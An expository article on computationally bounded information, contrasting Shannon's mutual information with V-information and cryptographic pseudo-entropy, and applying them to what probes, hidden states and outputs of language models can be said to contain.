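# Computationally bounded information and what trained models can be said to know

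## Why is it not enough to say that a network contains information?

Computationally bounded information is the information that a reader with limited computing power can get out of a piece of data. The standard theory of information, which Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s, sets no such limit. For example, a ciphertext, the scrambled form of a message, usually leaves only one message possible, so by Shannon's measure it contains all the information about the message, even though a reader with limited computing power and no key can learn nothing from it. Cryptographers, machine-learning researchers and logicians have each written definitions that account for this difference. These definitions now matter for artificial neural networks too, because researchers can sometimes extract from inside a network a fact that the network's own answers get wrong, and then have to decide whether the network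 knew it.

Shannon recognized in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, which he first wrote as a confidential report in 1946, that a text can contain enough information to determine a message even when finding that message is impractical. He considered the simple substitution cipher, in which a secret table swaps each letter of the alphabet for another. If the enemy intercepts 15 letters, many English messages still fit. With about 30 or more, generally only one does, so the intercepted text determines the message. But there are 26! possible tables, and Shannon calculated that a machine trying one every microsecond would need about 3 × 10¹² years to find the right one.

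Shannon distinguished the uncertainty that remains for an enemy with unlimited time from the average labour, in man-hours, needed to find the key. The labour depends heavily on the method. Codebreakers can solve a substitution cipher quickly by guessing one letter at a time and checking each guess against the letter frequencies of English, instead of trying whole tables. He warned that a designer has to be sure that no method breaks the system easily, which is much harder than checking the known methods.

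### Entropy, mutual information and the data processing inequality

Shannon's measure comes from his earlier paper, *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). The *entropy* of an uncertain quantity Y is the average surprise at learning its value, where an outcome of probability p counts for log₂(1/p) bits:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Suppose a ciphertext carries one of four orders: hold (probability 1/2), advance (1/4), retreat (1/8) or surrender (1/8). The surprises are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, so the entropy is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1.75 bits.

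*Mutual information* is the drop in that entropy when one also sees a second quantity X:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. If the ciphertext X determines the order, H(Y|X) is zero and I(X;Y) is the full 1.75 bits.

The *data processing inequality* then puts a limit on what any further work on X can achieve. For every function t,

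I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

Processing can lose information about Y but can never add any. Suppose a clerk who has the key notes down only whether the order was "hold" or something else. Half the time the order is "hold", and the note identifies it. The other half of the time, three orders remain possible, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which is 1.5 bits of uncertainty. On average 0.75 bits remain, so the mutual information has fallen from 1.75 bits to 1. A function that sends different inputs to different outputs (an *injective* function) loses no information.

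Decryption is also a function, so by the inequality it adds no information. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) argue that this conclusion is wrong for any reader who has to do the computation. Their example is RSA, a cipher whose encryption key is public. With unlimited computation one can get from the ciphertext to the plain text and back, so the two have identical mutual information with anything one might predict, yet every person and every learning program predicts better from the plain text. A codebreaker without the private key can still give "hold" only a probability of one half, as she did before intercepting the message. Her average surprise stays at 1.75 bits, so the ciphertext gives her 0 bits of usable information. (Practical RSA adds random padding to the message before encrypting it. Without padding, she could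 encrypt the four orders herself and see which one matches.) Xu and colleagues' measure, V-information, counts only the information that a chosen set of predictors can extract.

### What there is to look at inside a language model

A neural network is a long calculation that uses adjustable numbers called *weights*. Training adjusts the weights, which normally stay fixed afterward. The calculation runs in stages called *layers*. A language model first cuts its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer then uses the existing lists to compute a new one for every position in the text. The list at one layer and one position is a *hidden state*. In the models discussed here, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains, a hidden state depends only on the tokens up to its position, so only the state at the last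 token depends on the whole input.

The output layer uses that last state to compute a score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Australia is" and the only possible continuations are Sydney, with a score of 4, and Canberra, with a score of 3. The formula gives Sydney a probability of 73% and Canberra 27%. The difference between the two scores is the *readout margin*, here one point in favour of the wrong answer. The program then draws a token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. If asked this question many times, the model would answer correctly about one time in four.

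A *probe* is another way to get an answer out of a network. For example, a researcher runs the network on a few thousand statements already labelled true or false, stores the hidden states from one layer, and fits a small predictor that maps those states to the labels. If the predictor does well on new statements, people commonly say that the layer contains information about truth. Researchers disagree about how much of that success is due to the probe itself, and they use controls to test this. Probes, output scores and sampled answers are all *decoders*, which are procedures that turn a network's internal state or output into an answer to a question.

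A network can hold a fact in its hidden states or in its weights. If a user types "Ada was born in Porto. Where was Ada born?", the fact is in the hidden states that the network computes for that input, and it is gone when the calculation ends. The weights needn't contain anything about Ada. If the user instead asks for the capital of Australia, the prompt doesn't mention Canberra, so a network that answers correctly relies on something training left in its weights, which are the same for every input.

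### Why every layer holds the answer

Shannon's mutual information gives a strange result for a network's hidden states, a problem that first surfaced in research on how networks learn. According to the information bottleneck theory, a network learns by discarding whatever in its input has no bearing on the label. Its proponents estimated the mutual information between input and layer over the course of training and saw the estimates shrink. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) explains why the true quantity could not have shrunk. A network with fixed weights is deterministic, and if its layers use smooth, strictly increasing functions such as tanh, different inputs produce different states, even if the states differ only slightly. The mutual information between input and layer then equals the entropy of the input (or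 is infinite, for continuous inputs) at every layer and for any weights. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy call it "vacuous". The estimates changed because they were computed by sorting the states into bins, and the binned figure tracked how closely inputs with the same label clustered together.

A layer also contains as much information about the *label* as the input does, whatever the weights. One fix is to add random noise to every neuron's output. The amount of information then depends on the weights, but it describes a noisy copy of the network.

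*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) applied the point to language. Under a mild assumption, the hidden states of a model such as BERT have exactly as much mutual information with, say, parts of speech as the raw sentence does. If probing means estimating this quantity, it tells a researcher nothing about the network. A follow-up, *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021), calls the result counter-intuitive and treats mutual information as an upper limit on what anyone could extract.

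The mild assumption is essentially that different sentences get different states. This looked doubtful for large text-generating models, because nearly all of them are transformers, whose individual parts are many-to-one. Normalisation, for example, discards scale. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that a transformer as a whole still gives different inputs different states, with probability one over the random numbers from which training starts.

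The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their last hidden states as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic (near every point a power series describes it), so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of no volume, as a curve has no area. The paper rules out the first case by constructing one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different last hidden states. Prompts have a maximum length, so there are finitely many pairs, and the weight settings that give any pair the same last hidden state still have no volume in total. A random start misses them. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, can stretch and bend a region of weight settings but can't flatten it into one of no volume, so training doesn't reach them either.

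Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions. They compared the last hidden states of 100,000 prompts, around 5 billion pairs, and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest prompts were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last, while the threshold for a collision was one millionth. For GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, they then took the ten most similar prompts, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model. They again found no collisions.

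The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers round. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) points out that its guarantee for training does not cover common practices such as clipping the updates or training in low precision. He tested Llama and Qwen models and found no collisions at normal precision or when he rounded the hidden states to 8 bits. At 4 bits, where each number can take only sixteen values, a modest number appeared in the deeper layers. These collisions hardly affect Shannon's measure, because a few among a great many prompts reduce the information by only a tiny fraction of a bit.

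Let X be a factual question and Y its correct answer. The question determines the answer, so I(X;Y) equals H(Y), and because the network maps inputs injectively to its last hidden state, that state's mutual information with Y is also H(Y). But this map is already injective at random initialization. By this measure, a network trained on no text "contains" the capital of Australia as fully as one trained on an encyclopedia, and so does the question itself. For the weights, the measure fails in the opposite direction. The weights of one finished network are a constant, which has no entropy, so their mutual information with any answer is zero. One can let the weights vary by imagining many training runs, but that measures what training leaves behind in general and reveals little about the particular network.

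### Determining the answer and finding it

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that if a probe fails, it isn't because the information is missing. But their method for recovering prompts, SIPIT, shows how much recovery depends on the decoder. Given the hidden states at every position of one layer, SIPIT tries candidates for the first token, runs the network on each, and keeps the one whose state matches. It then repeats this for each later token in turn. The codebreaker uses the same method when she encrypts the four orders herself and compares the results. SIPIT is feasible because it can check a guess about a small part of the prompt, and Shannon's substitution cipher was weak for the same reason. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a ten-token prompt takes at most 320,000 trials, whereas testing whole prompts would take about 10⁴⁵.

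On GPT-2 Small, with 20-token prompts, SIPIT recovered every token in 28 seconds on average. The same search with candidates in random order also recovered everything, but took 65 minutes. An earlier gradient-based method ran for 102 minutes and recovered nothing. All of this requires the states at every position. The theorem covers the case where only the last state is available, but the paper leaves an efficient algorithm for that case to future work. Even a perfect inversion recovers only the question, and answering it still requires knowing the geography.

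Some later authors include feasibility in their definitions. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) counts a model as invertible only if its inverse can be found in practice. The legal stakes also depend on feasibility. The Hamburg data protection commissioner argued in 2024 that a language model's weights are not personal data, because training turns text into abstract mathematical representations. Nikolaou and colleagues reply that this leaves out hidden states, from which one can recover the user's exact words, so a company that stores them is in effect storing the text.

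A further case concerns a model's outputs rather than its hidden states. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) gave a model a hidden instruction to love a certain animal and had it only continue sequences of numbers. They extended the injectivity result to output probabilities and showed that, averaged over unlimited samples, no other instruction fits the numbers as well as the true one. In practice they had 10,000 samples per animal. They gave each search method 20 attempts to name the animal. Seven standard methods never named it, and an eighth named it 7 times. Their own method, which first fits an instruction made of raw numbers and then has the same model put it into words, named it 18 times.

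The number sequences, and their mutual information with the instruction, were the same for all nine methods. Someone who had tried only the first seven would have had good practical reason to say that the sequences contained nothing about animals. Shannon's measure does not account for a reader's limited time and methods, so we cannot use it to decide what "contains" or "knows" should mean for such a reader.

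## How is information measured for a reader with limited means?

Xu and colleagues define information through a prediction game. A reader states probabilities for the possible values of Y, either after seeing X or with no input at all. If she gave probability p to the value that turns out to be true, her *log loss* is log₂(1/p) bits. She must choose her rule for turning X into probabilities from a fixed set V, the *predictive family*, whereas Shannon's theory allows any rule. V might be all linear models, all neural networks of a given shape, or all programs that finish within a second.

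Each rule f in V accepts either a value x or the symbol ∅, which stands for "no input", and returns a probability distribution over the values of Y. The *V-entropy* of Y is the lowest average log loss that any rule in V can reach, with or without the input:

H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[X](Y)]

H_V(Y) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[∅](Y)]

E is the average over the pairs (X, Y) that occur, and inf (the infimum) is the smallest value that the losses reach or come arbitrarily close to. *V-information* is the difference:

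I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

For the codebreaker without the key, both terms are 1.75 bits, so he gets no information. For the clerk who has the key, the second term is zero, so he gets all 1.75 bits.

When V contains every possible rule, V-entropy equals Shannon's entropy and V-information equals mutual information. If the true distribution of Y for some x is p and the reader predicts q, her average loss is the entropy of p plus a penalty for the mismatch, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. With every rule available, she can predict the true distribution for each x, so the penalty is zero and only the entropy remains.

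Now let Y be a number, and let every rule in V forecast a bell curve of variance 1/2, centred on a + bx when the reader sees x and on a constant when she doesn't. The log loss of such a forecast (in natural logarithms) is the squared distance between y and the centre, plus a fixed amount. Without x, the best centre is the mean of Y, and the expected squared distance is Var(Y). With x, the best centre is the regression line, and the expected squared distance is the mean squared error around that line. V-information is the difference between the two, Var(Y) × R², where R² is the share of the variance that the line explains. Forecasters sometimes drop the factor Var(Y). *When Does Text Inform?* (2026), for instance, uses R² alone to measure how much a text helps to predict a time series, which is equivalent if Y is first scaled to variance one.

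### Permission to ignore the input

V must satisfy one condition, called *optional ignorance*. If some rule in V can return a distribution P, V must also contain a rule that returns P for every input, including ∅. Most learning models satisfy this condition because their input weights can be set to zero, leaving the constant term to produce P.

If V didn't have to let the reader ignore her input, V-information could be negative. Suppose X and Y are independent fair coins, and V contains a single rule that predicts 50:50 for Y without input and gives 90% probability to whatever X shows otherwise. Without input, the reader's expected log loss is 1 bit. With X, her loss is 0.15 bits half the time and 3.32 bits the other half, or 1.74 bits on average. The V-information is therefore 1 − 1.74 = −0.74 bits.

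Under this condition, V-information is never negative, because V contains a rule that returns, for every x, the same distribution as the best rule without input. A reader who sees X can therefore always do at least as well as one who doesn't.

V-information is also zero when X and Y are independent. For any particular x, the rule f returns a single distribution, which optional ignorance lets the reader state without input. Y has the same distribution whatever x is, so for every x the average loss of f's answer on Y is at least H_V(Y). Seeing X therefore can't lower the loss, and the previous argument shows that it can't raise the lowest achievable loss either.

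V-entropy, with or without the input, can only fall or stay the same when V grows, because a search through a larger set can't end at a higher minimum. V-information is the difference between these two entropies, so it can rise or fall. Suppose Y is 1 nine times out of ten and X is a copy of Y. Let V contain a rule that copies X with full confidence, and three constant rules, "certainly 0", "certainly 1" and "50:50". Without input the best choice is 50:50, with a loss of 1 bit, because each of the "certain" rules sometimes gives the true value a probability of zero. With X the loss is zero, so the V-information is 1 bit. If V also contains a constant rule for every other probability, the best choice without input is 90:10, with a loss of 0.47 bits, and the V-information drops to 0.47 bits. The Shannon information is also 0.47 bits, so the smaller family's V-information was higher than the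 Shannon information.

If the input-free rules in V already cover every distribution on Y, then H_V(Y) equals Shannon's H(Y) for V and any larger family. V-information therefore can't fall as V grows, and it can't exceed the Shannon mutual information. In *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021) attach a similar condition to their claim that a task is at least as easy for a larger family.

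### Two bits and their XOR

Let x₁ and x₂ be independent fair bits and let Y be their XOR, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. The two bits together determine Y, so they carry 1 bit of Shannon information about Y. Let V be logistic regression, which computes a score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and gives Y = 1 the probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

The scores for (0,0) and (1,1), where Y is 0, add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, and so do the scores for (0,1) and (1,0), where Y is 1. The average score is therefore the same for both values of Y, whatever the weights. Log loss is convex in the score, so for each value of Y, spreading the scores around their average can only raise the average loss. The reader does best by giving all four inputs the same score, and the best such score is 0, which corresponds to a probability of one half. Her average loss is then 1 bit, the same as with no input, so the V-information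 is 0.

If the reader also gets a third input, the product x₁x₂, she can use the score k(2x₁ + 2x₂ − 4x₁x₂ − 1), which is k when the bits differ and −k when they match. At k = 5 the loss is about 0.01 bits, and it approaches zero as k grows, so the V-information is 1 bit. The Shannon information was already 1 bit and did not change, because the product is a function of the two bits, but a reader limited to weighted sums needed the product to use that information. If V had been the set of small networks with one hidden layer, which can do the equivalent of the multiplication, the raw bits alone would have given her 1 bit.

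Xu and colleagues show the same effect with videos of two moving digits. When the digits move by fixed rules, every pair of frames has the same mutual information, so mutual information cannot be used to recover the frames' order. With an image-prediction network as the predictive family, V-information depended on how far apart two frames were, and an algorithm that linked the frames with the highest V-information recovered their order for distances under nine frames.

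### Easy in one direction

Mutual information is symmetric, but V-information isn't. Two large primes and their product determine each other, so each gives full Shannon information about the other. Let V be all methods whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A method in V can easily compute the product from the primes, but nobody has published one that recovers the primes from the product on an ordinary computer.

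Cryptographers call a function *one-way* if it is easy to compute but no efficient method inverts it on more than a negligible share of random inputs. For such a function h, Xu and colleagues conclude that I_V(X → h(X)) is far greater than I_V(h(X) → X), but this does not always hold. A function that applies a one-way function to the first half of its input and copies the second half is still one-way, yet its output reveals half of the input, so the two quantities differ by at most a factor of two. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, though most of modern cryptography assumes they do.

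### Estimating it from a sample

A researcher rarely knows the true distribution of X and Y. She has N sampled pairs, and she can compute an *empirical* V-information, Î_V, by replacing each average in the definition with an average over the sample. Xu and colleagues bound the error. If every log-probability that a rule in V assigns lies between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

|I_V − Î_V| ≤ 4R + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

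R is the *Rademacher complexity* of the family, which measures how well its rules can fit noise. To compute it, one attaches a random plus or minus sign to each sampled pair, finds the largest absolute total of signed log-probabilities that any rule in the family can reach, divides that total by N, and averages the result over many draws. For simple families, R typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

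The guarantee is loose for modest samples. Suppose no rule assigns a probability below 0.7%, which makes B about 5, and the researcher wants 95% confidence. With 10,000 examples, the second term alone is 0.27 in natural units, or 0.39 bits, while the answer to a yes/no question carries at most 1 bit. She needs a million examples to reduce the term to 0.04 bits. Still, estimators of Shannon information do worse on data with many dimensions. One popular estimator can never return more than the logarithm of the number of examples it processes at once, and the variance of another grows at least exponentially with the quantity it estimates.

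The theorem also assumes that she has found the best rule in V for her sample. Ordinary training finds it for logistic regression, because any local minimum of the loss is also a global one. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) acknowledge in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* that nothing guarantees this for a large language model. Such a model can also memorise random labels, which keeps R large and the bound loose.

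In practice, researchers estimate V-information by training one model with the input and one without, then comparing their losses on fresh examples. Apart from sampling noise, a trained model's loss can only overstate the V-entropy. Overstating H_V(Y|X) lowers the V-information estimate, while overstating H_V(Y) raises it. The input-free model only has to learn how common each label is, so its error tends to be small and the estimate is usually too low. It can even fall slightly below zero. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) uses such estimates to build ten tests for dataset flaws and treats anything under 0.01 bits as zero.

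Overtraining makes the estimate of V-information worse. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four language models on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which a model must judge whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. After ten passes through the data, the measured V-information was at its lowest for every model, although accuracy had barely fallen. The models had started assigning lower probability to the right label long before they began to choose the wrong one.

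### What one input adds to another

Often the question is what X adds to something the reader already has. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, define *conditional V-information* for this purpose:

I_V(X → Y | B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B, X)

In the XOR example, let B be the two bits and X their product. Logistic regression has a loss of 1 bit with B alone and approaches zero loss with both B and X, so X adds 1 bit of information for logistic regression. The conditional Shannon information of X given B is zero, because B determines X. Logistic regression gets 0.31 bits from X alone and none from B alone, so the separate contributions don't add up to the 1 bit it gets from both.

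With several inputs, optional ignorance has to hold for each one separately. Hewitt and colleagues give an example where it fails, a network whose first layer has fixed random weights. That layer mixes the inputs, so the network can't ignore one and use another. If training can adjust the first layer, it can set the unwanted input's weights to zero.

Hewitt and colleagues measured how well each layer of RoBERTa, a language model, supports predictions of a word's part of speech. Since Shannon's measure can't distinguish the layers, they took V to be linear predictors. The usual approach subtracts what one can already predict from the embedding layer, where each token has a list of numbers that doesn't depend on the rest of the sentence. By that subtraction, layer 4 offers 0.219 bits more than the embeddings and layer 12, the last, offers only 0.175 more. Nearly all of this drop is information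 that the embedding could supply, because later layers retain less information about which word they started from, and the word alone often settles its part of speech. When they gave the predictor the embedding together with the layer, layer 4 added 0.226 bits and layer 12 added 0.219.

Ethayarajh and colleagues used the conditional form on a dataset of tweets labeled as hate speech, merely offensive, or neither. For the model BERT, the full text carried 0.724 bits about the label. Fifty offensive words carried 0.490 bits, of which 0.482 bits remained after accounting for the tweet's sentiment. A model could therefore score well on this dataset mostly by looking for offensive words.

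### One example at a time

V-information is an average, and one can split it up by example. Let g be the best rule in V without the input and g′ the best rule with it. The *pointwise V-information* of a pair (x, y), from Ethayarajh and colleagues, is

PVI(x → y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y)

Suppose the true order is "retreat", and the reader gave it a probability of 1/8 before seeing the message. A clear message that raises this probability to 1 gives the reader 3 bits. A garbled one that lowers it to 1/32 gives −2 bits. Single values can be negative even though the average can't, because g′ is the best rule on average but can mislead on a particular input.

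BERT's lowest PVI on the SNLI test set was −9.97 bits. The first sentence was "Twenty five people are marching", the second described a man playing a trombone on the sidewalk, and the label was neutral. After reading the pair, the model gave the correct label about a thousandth of the probability it gave with no input. Other very low scores came from errors in the data. One pair describes a woman laughing and then says she is not laughing, but is labelled "follows from". Sorting by PVI is therefore an easy way to look for mislabelled examples.

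Frey and Ethayarajh applied the pointwise form to more than six million product listings on Etsy. They used GPT-5-mini as a stand-in for a shopping agent and had it decide whether to select each listing. Then they trained Llama-3.1-8B to predict the decision with and without the listing's text, separately for listings from before and after the release of ChatGPT. The later listings carried 0.143 bits more about the decision, over 40% of the largest possible rise, while people in a parallel study gained little or nothing. A higher figure means the text makes the agent's decision more predictable, not necessarily that the agent buys more. The data are observational, so sellers may have optimised their listings on purpose or just copied successful ones.

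### What the number depends on

V-information depends on the data distribution as well as the reader. In the XOR example, suppose that the input (1,1) never occurs and the other three are equally likely. Y is then x₁ + x₂, and logistic regression predicts it perfectly. The V-information rises from 0 to 0.92 bits, the full entropy of Y, even though the family and the rule linking the bits to Y are the same. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that the review "That was great!" can have one pointwise value among restaurant reviews and another among film reviews. A figure measured on one set of questions therefore doesn't carry over to another.

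V-information also describes the best rule in V, which may not be the rule anyone uses. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) gives an example of two systems with the same 1 bit of V-information, one of which never makes a mistake while the other is wrong half the time. A 2026 paper on communication between AI systems, *From Source Reconstruction to Predictive State Preservation*, distinguishes failures where the message lacks the information, where the receiver's family of predictors can't use it, and where the deployed predictor is badly trained. Similarly, the V-information in a network's hidden state measures how much the best probe in V could read there, though the network's own output layer may do much worse.

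The measured information depends most on V, the chosen family of models. The theory doesn't determine that choice, which Hewitt and colleagues write should be made for "theory-external reasons". The hate-speech figures change with the family. Using the smaller model DistilGPT2 in place of BERT, Zhang and colleagues found 0.649 bits in the full tweets and 0.563 in the offensive words. The words' share rose from about two thirds to almost nine tenths, though differences in how the two teams ran the test may explain part of the rise. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, find that whether two networks represent their inputs alike also depends on V, since representations that differ under a rigid family can be identical under a more flexible one.

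Xu and colleagues show that the choice of predictor family matters in practice. Some methods for fair machine learning transform a person's data so that a predictor can't recover a sensitive attribute such as race or gender. On three standard datasets, the transformed data withstood the kind of predictor that the designers had trained against, but other families of neural networks extracted more information about the attribute. Researchers disagree about which family is right for the hidden states of a language model.

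A subtler problem is that the infimum picks the best rule in V and ignores how hard that rule is to find. Suppose the enemy always uses the same RSA key pair, and let V contain every program short and fast enough to run on a laptop. A private key is only a few hundred digits long, so one of those programs has the right key written into it. That program decrypts every message, so the V-entropy given the ciphertext is zero, and the codebreaker's ciphertext is counted as containing all 1.75 bits. She still can't read it, because she doesn't know which program to run. To get the sensible answer of 0 bits, we have to leave such programs out of V or treat the key as random, so that no single short program can contain every key. Cryptographers do the latter, and they were measuring apparent randomness this way, under the name pseudo-entropy, long before V-information.

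## What did cryptography measure when it defined pseudo-entropy?

Pseudo-entropy measures how random something looks to an attacker with limited computing power. Suppose the attacker must say which of two sources a string came from. She runs a *test*, a program that reads the string and outputs 0 or 1. The test's *advantage* is the difference between its probabilities of outputting 1 on strings from the two sources. In 1984 Goldwasser and Micali called two sources *computationally indistinguishable* if no efficient test has more than a tiny advantage.

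Precise statements use two parameters, s and ε, and require that no circuit with at most s logic gates has an advantage above ε. A circuit handles inputs of one length and may have any constants built in. Asymptotic statements let the input length n grow. A circuit then counts as efficient if its size grows no faster than some power of n (*polynomial* size), and an advantage counts as tiny if it shrinks faster than 1/nᶜ for every constant c (a *negligible* advantage).

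The basic example is a *pseudorandom generator*, a fixed function that stretches a short random string, the *seed*, into a longer one that looks random. If a generator turns 128 bits into 256, with a different output for each seed, it has 2¹²⁸ equally likely outputs, so the true entropy is 128 bits. An attacker with unlimited time could run it on every seed and check whether her string is among the outputs. A truly random 256-bit string would be among them with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, so she would almost never be wrong. But no efficient test has more than a tiny advantage in distinguishing the outputs from random 256-bit strings, so their apparent entropy is 256 bits. Building a seed into the circuit, which broke the fixed RSA key, doesn't help here, because the seed is drawn afresh each time and a circuit with one seed built in can identify only one of the 2¹²⁸ outputs.

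In 1999 Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby turned this into a general measure. A source has pseudo-entropy at least k if it is indistinguishable from some source with entropy at least k. The definition says "at least" because, as *Inaccessible Entropy I* (2020) notes, every source is also indistinguishable from one with very little entropy, so "at most" would be useless. Suppose we draw a long list of strings from the source, fix the list, and then pick from it at random. The number of circuits of a given size is limited, so if the list is long enough, none of them can distinguish these picks from the source. For circuits of 2⁴⁰ gates and an advantage of 2⁻¹⁰, a list of fewer than 2⁷⁰ strings is enough, so even uniformly random 256-bit strings look like a source with under 70 bits of entropy. The informative number is therefore the highest entropy among the sources that the circuits can't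 distinguish from the original.

### Guessing, compressing and recognising

Average surprise is a poor measure for a secret key, because an attacker may need only one lucky guess. Karanko's *Different Flavours of HILL Pseudoentropy and Yao Incompressibility Entropy* describes a string that is all zeros half the time and otherwise a 1 followed by random bits. A 256-bit string of this kind has a Shannon entropy of 128.5 bits, but an attacker who guesses "all zeros" is right half the time. *Min-entropy* is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of the most likely value. It is 1 bit for this string and also for the four orders, because "hold" has probability one half. If the attacker has also seen some X, *average min-entropy* replaces p with the success rate of the best possible guesser who sees X. With the clerk's note ("hold" or "something else"), that guesser is right three times in four,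 so the average min-entropy is 0.42 bits.

*Some Notions of Entropy for Cryptography* (Reyzin, 2011) and *Computational Analogues of Entropy* (Barak, Shaltiel and Wigderson, 2003) compare several computational versions of min-entropy. In the table, Y is the secret, X is what the attacker sees, and "size s" means that the attacker's circuits have size at most s.

| Version | Y has at least k bits given X if |
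|---|---|
| HILL (after Håstad and his co-authors) | some Z has average min-entropy k given X, and no circuit of size s distinguishes (X, Z) from (X, Y) with an advantage above ε |
| Metric | for each circuit of size s there is such a Z, which may differ from circuit to circuit |
| Unpredictability | some Z passes the same tests as in the HILL version, and no circuit of size s guesses Z from X with probability above 2⁻ᵏ |
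| Yao (incompressibility) | no pair of circuits of total size s, both seeing X, can squeeze Y into ℓ < k bits and restore it with probability above 2^(ℓ−k) + ε |

Without limits on computation, all four versions amount to the same thing. With limits, the HILL version is the strictest. A source with k bits of HILL entropy can't be compressed below k bits, because the compressor could be used to tell it apart from a source with k bits of min-entropy. The test compresses a string to ℓ bits, restores it and checks whether it is unchanged. At most 2^ℓ strings can pass, and a source with k bits of min-entropy produces each with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ, so its strings pass with probability at most 2^(ℓ−k). If strings from the original source pass noticeably more often, the test distinguishes the two sources.

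Metric entropy is at least as high as HILL entropy, since it allows a different Z for each circuit. For ordinary circuits the two are almost the same. Barak and colleagues show that metric entropy against circuits about n/δ² times larger, with an advantage smaller by δ, implies the same amount of HILL entropy. For 256-bit strings and δ = 0.01, that factor is about 2.5 million. Their proof had a gap, which Reingold, Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan closed in 2008. The two measures differ enormously for programs that read a string once with little memory. Against such programs, a short random block repeated many times has nearly full metric entropy but very little HILL entropy. When an n-bit string has n bits of apparent entropy, all the unconditional versions agree up to small losses, because only the uniform distribution has n bits of entropy.

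Unpredictability entropy can exceed HILL entropy because an answer can be hard to find but easy to check, a gap that SIPIT also exploits. Vadhan's *Computational Entropy* gives the example of a one-to-one one-way function f. An attacker who sees f(y) can't efficiently find y, so y has substantial unpredictability entropy given f(y). But she can check any proposed value by applying f and comparing the result with f(y). This test always accepts the true y and rejects any substitute that is uncertain given f(y), so the HILL entropy is negligible.

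Yao entropy is never lower than unpredictability entropy. Reyzin reports that Hsiao, Lu and Reyzin proved in a 2007 paper that Yao entropy can exceed HILL entropy when the attacker has side information. Cryptographers turn an uneven secret into a uniform-looking key by hashing it with an *extractor*. When Yao entropy is higher, measuring it may let them extract more bits. Every efficient extractor works on a source with HILL entropy, but for Yao entropy, Barak and colleagues could prove this only for extractors with a special recovery procedure.

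Apparent entropy can also fall when data is added. If a generator stretches a 128-bit seed into a 256-bit output, the output alone has 256 bits of apparent entropy, but the output followed by the seed has only 128, because a test can rerun the generator on the seed and compare the results. Shannon entropy cannot fall this way, since a pair is at least as uncertain as either of its parts.

### What a leak costs

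If b bits of information about the secret Y leak to the attacker, its true average min-entropy falls by at most b. Unpredictability in its simplest form, where the attacker must guess Y itself, also falls by at most b. An attacker who hasn't seen the leaked bits can guess them correctly with probability at least 2⁻ᵇ, so seeing them multiplies her chance of success by at most 2ᵇ. Yao entropy also falls by at most b, because a compressor could append the leaked bits to its code, though it may have to try all 2ᵇ possible leaks to find one that works.

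HILL entropy is harder to handle, because the substitute Z must now be indistinguishable from the secret to a test that also sees the leak. Reyzin gives two results for closely related definitions. Fuller and Reyzin considered metric entropy with tests that output a number between 0 and 1. They found that the entropy falls by at most b bits, but the advantage ε grows by a factor of 2ᵇ. Gentry and Wichs let the substitute replace the leak as well as the secret. The entropy again falls by at most b bits, and ε only doubles, but the guarantee covers only circuits smaller by a factor polynomial in 2ᵇ.

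With ε = 2⁻⁸⁰ and a leak of 30 bits, the first result guarantees that the advantage is below 2⁻⁵⁰. It can't guarantee anything for long leaks, because leaking the generator's 128-bit seed reveals the whole output and removes all 256 bits of apparent entropy.

### Hard to predict and random-looking

Cryptographers wanted these measures mainly to turn hard problems into strings that look random. Yao proved the basic link in 1982. Let Y be a string of ℓ bits, where ℓ grows no faster than the logarithm of n. Then Y looks uniformly random to every efficient test given X if and only if no efficient program can guess Y from X with probability noticeably above 2^(−ℓ), the success rate of blind guessing.

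Vadhan and Zheng extended this to partial hardness in work from 2012 to 2014. Efficient programs guess Y with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ, up to a negligible amount, if and only if Y is indistinguishable from some Z with average min-entropy k given X. For Shannon entropy they replaced the chance of a correct guess with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. This is the penalty from the previous section, the extra log loss that a predictor pays for stating probabilities different from the true ones. Their theorem says that these two conditions are equivalent, up to negligible amounts:

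- every efficient predictor of Y from X pays a KL divergence of at least k;
- some Z that is indistinguishable from Y given X has entropy H(Z|X) at least H(Y|X) + k.

This property holds in general only for short Y. For the one-to-one function f, y is hard to predict given f(y), but its apparent entropy is negligible because a test can check any candidate against f(y). When Y has only a few possible values, checking candidates gives an attacker no advantage over guessing, because she could try them all.

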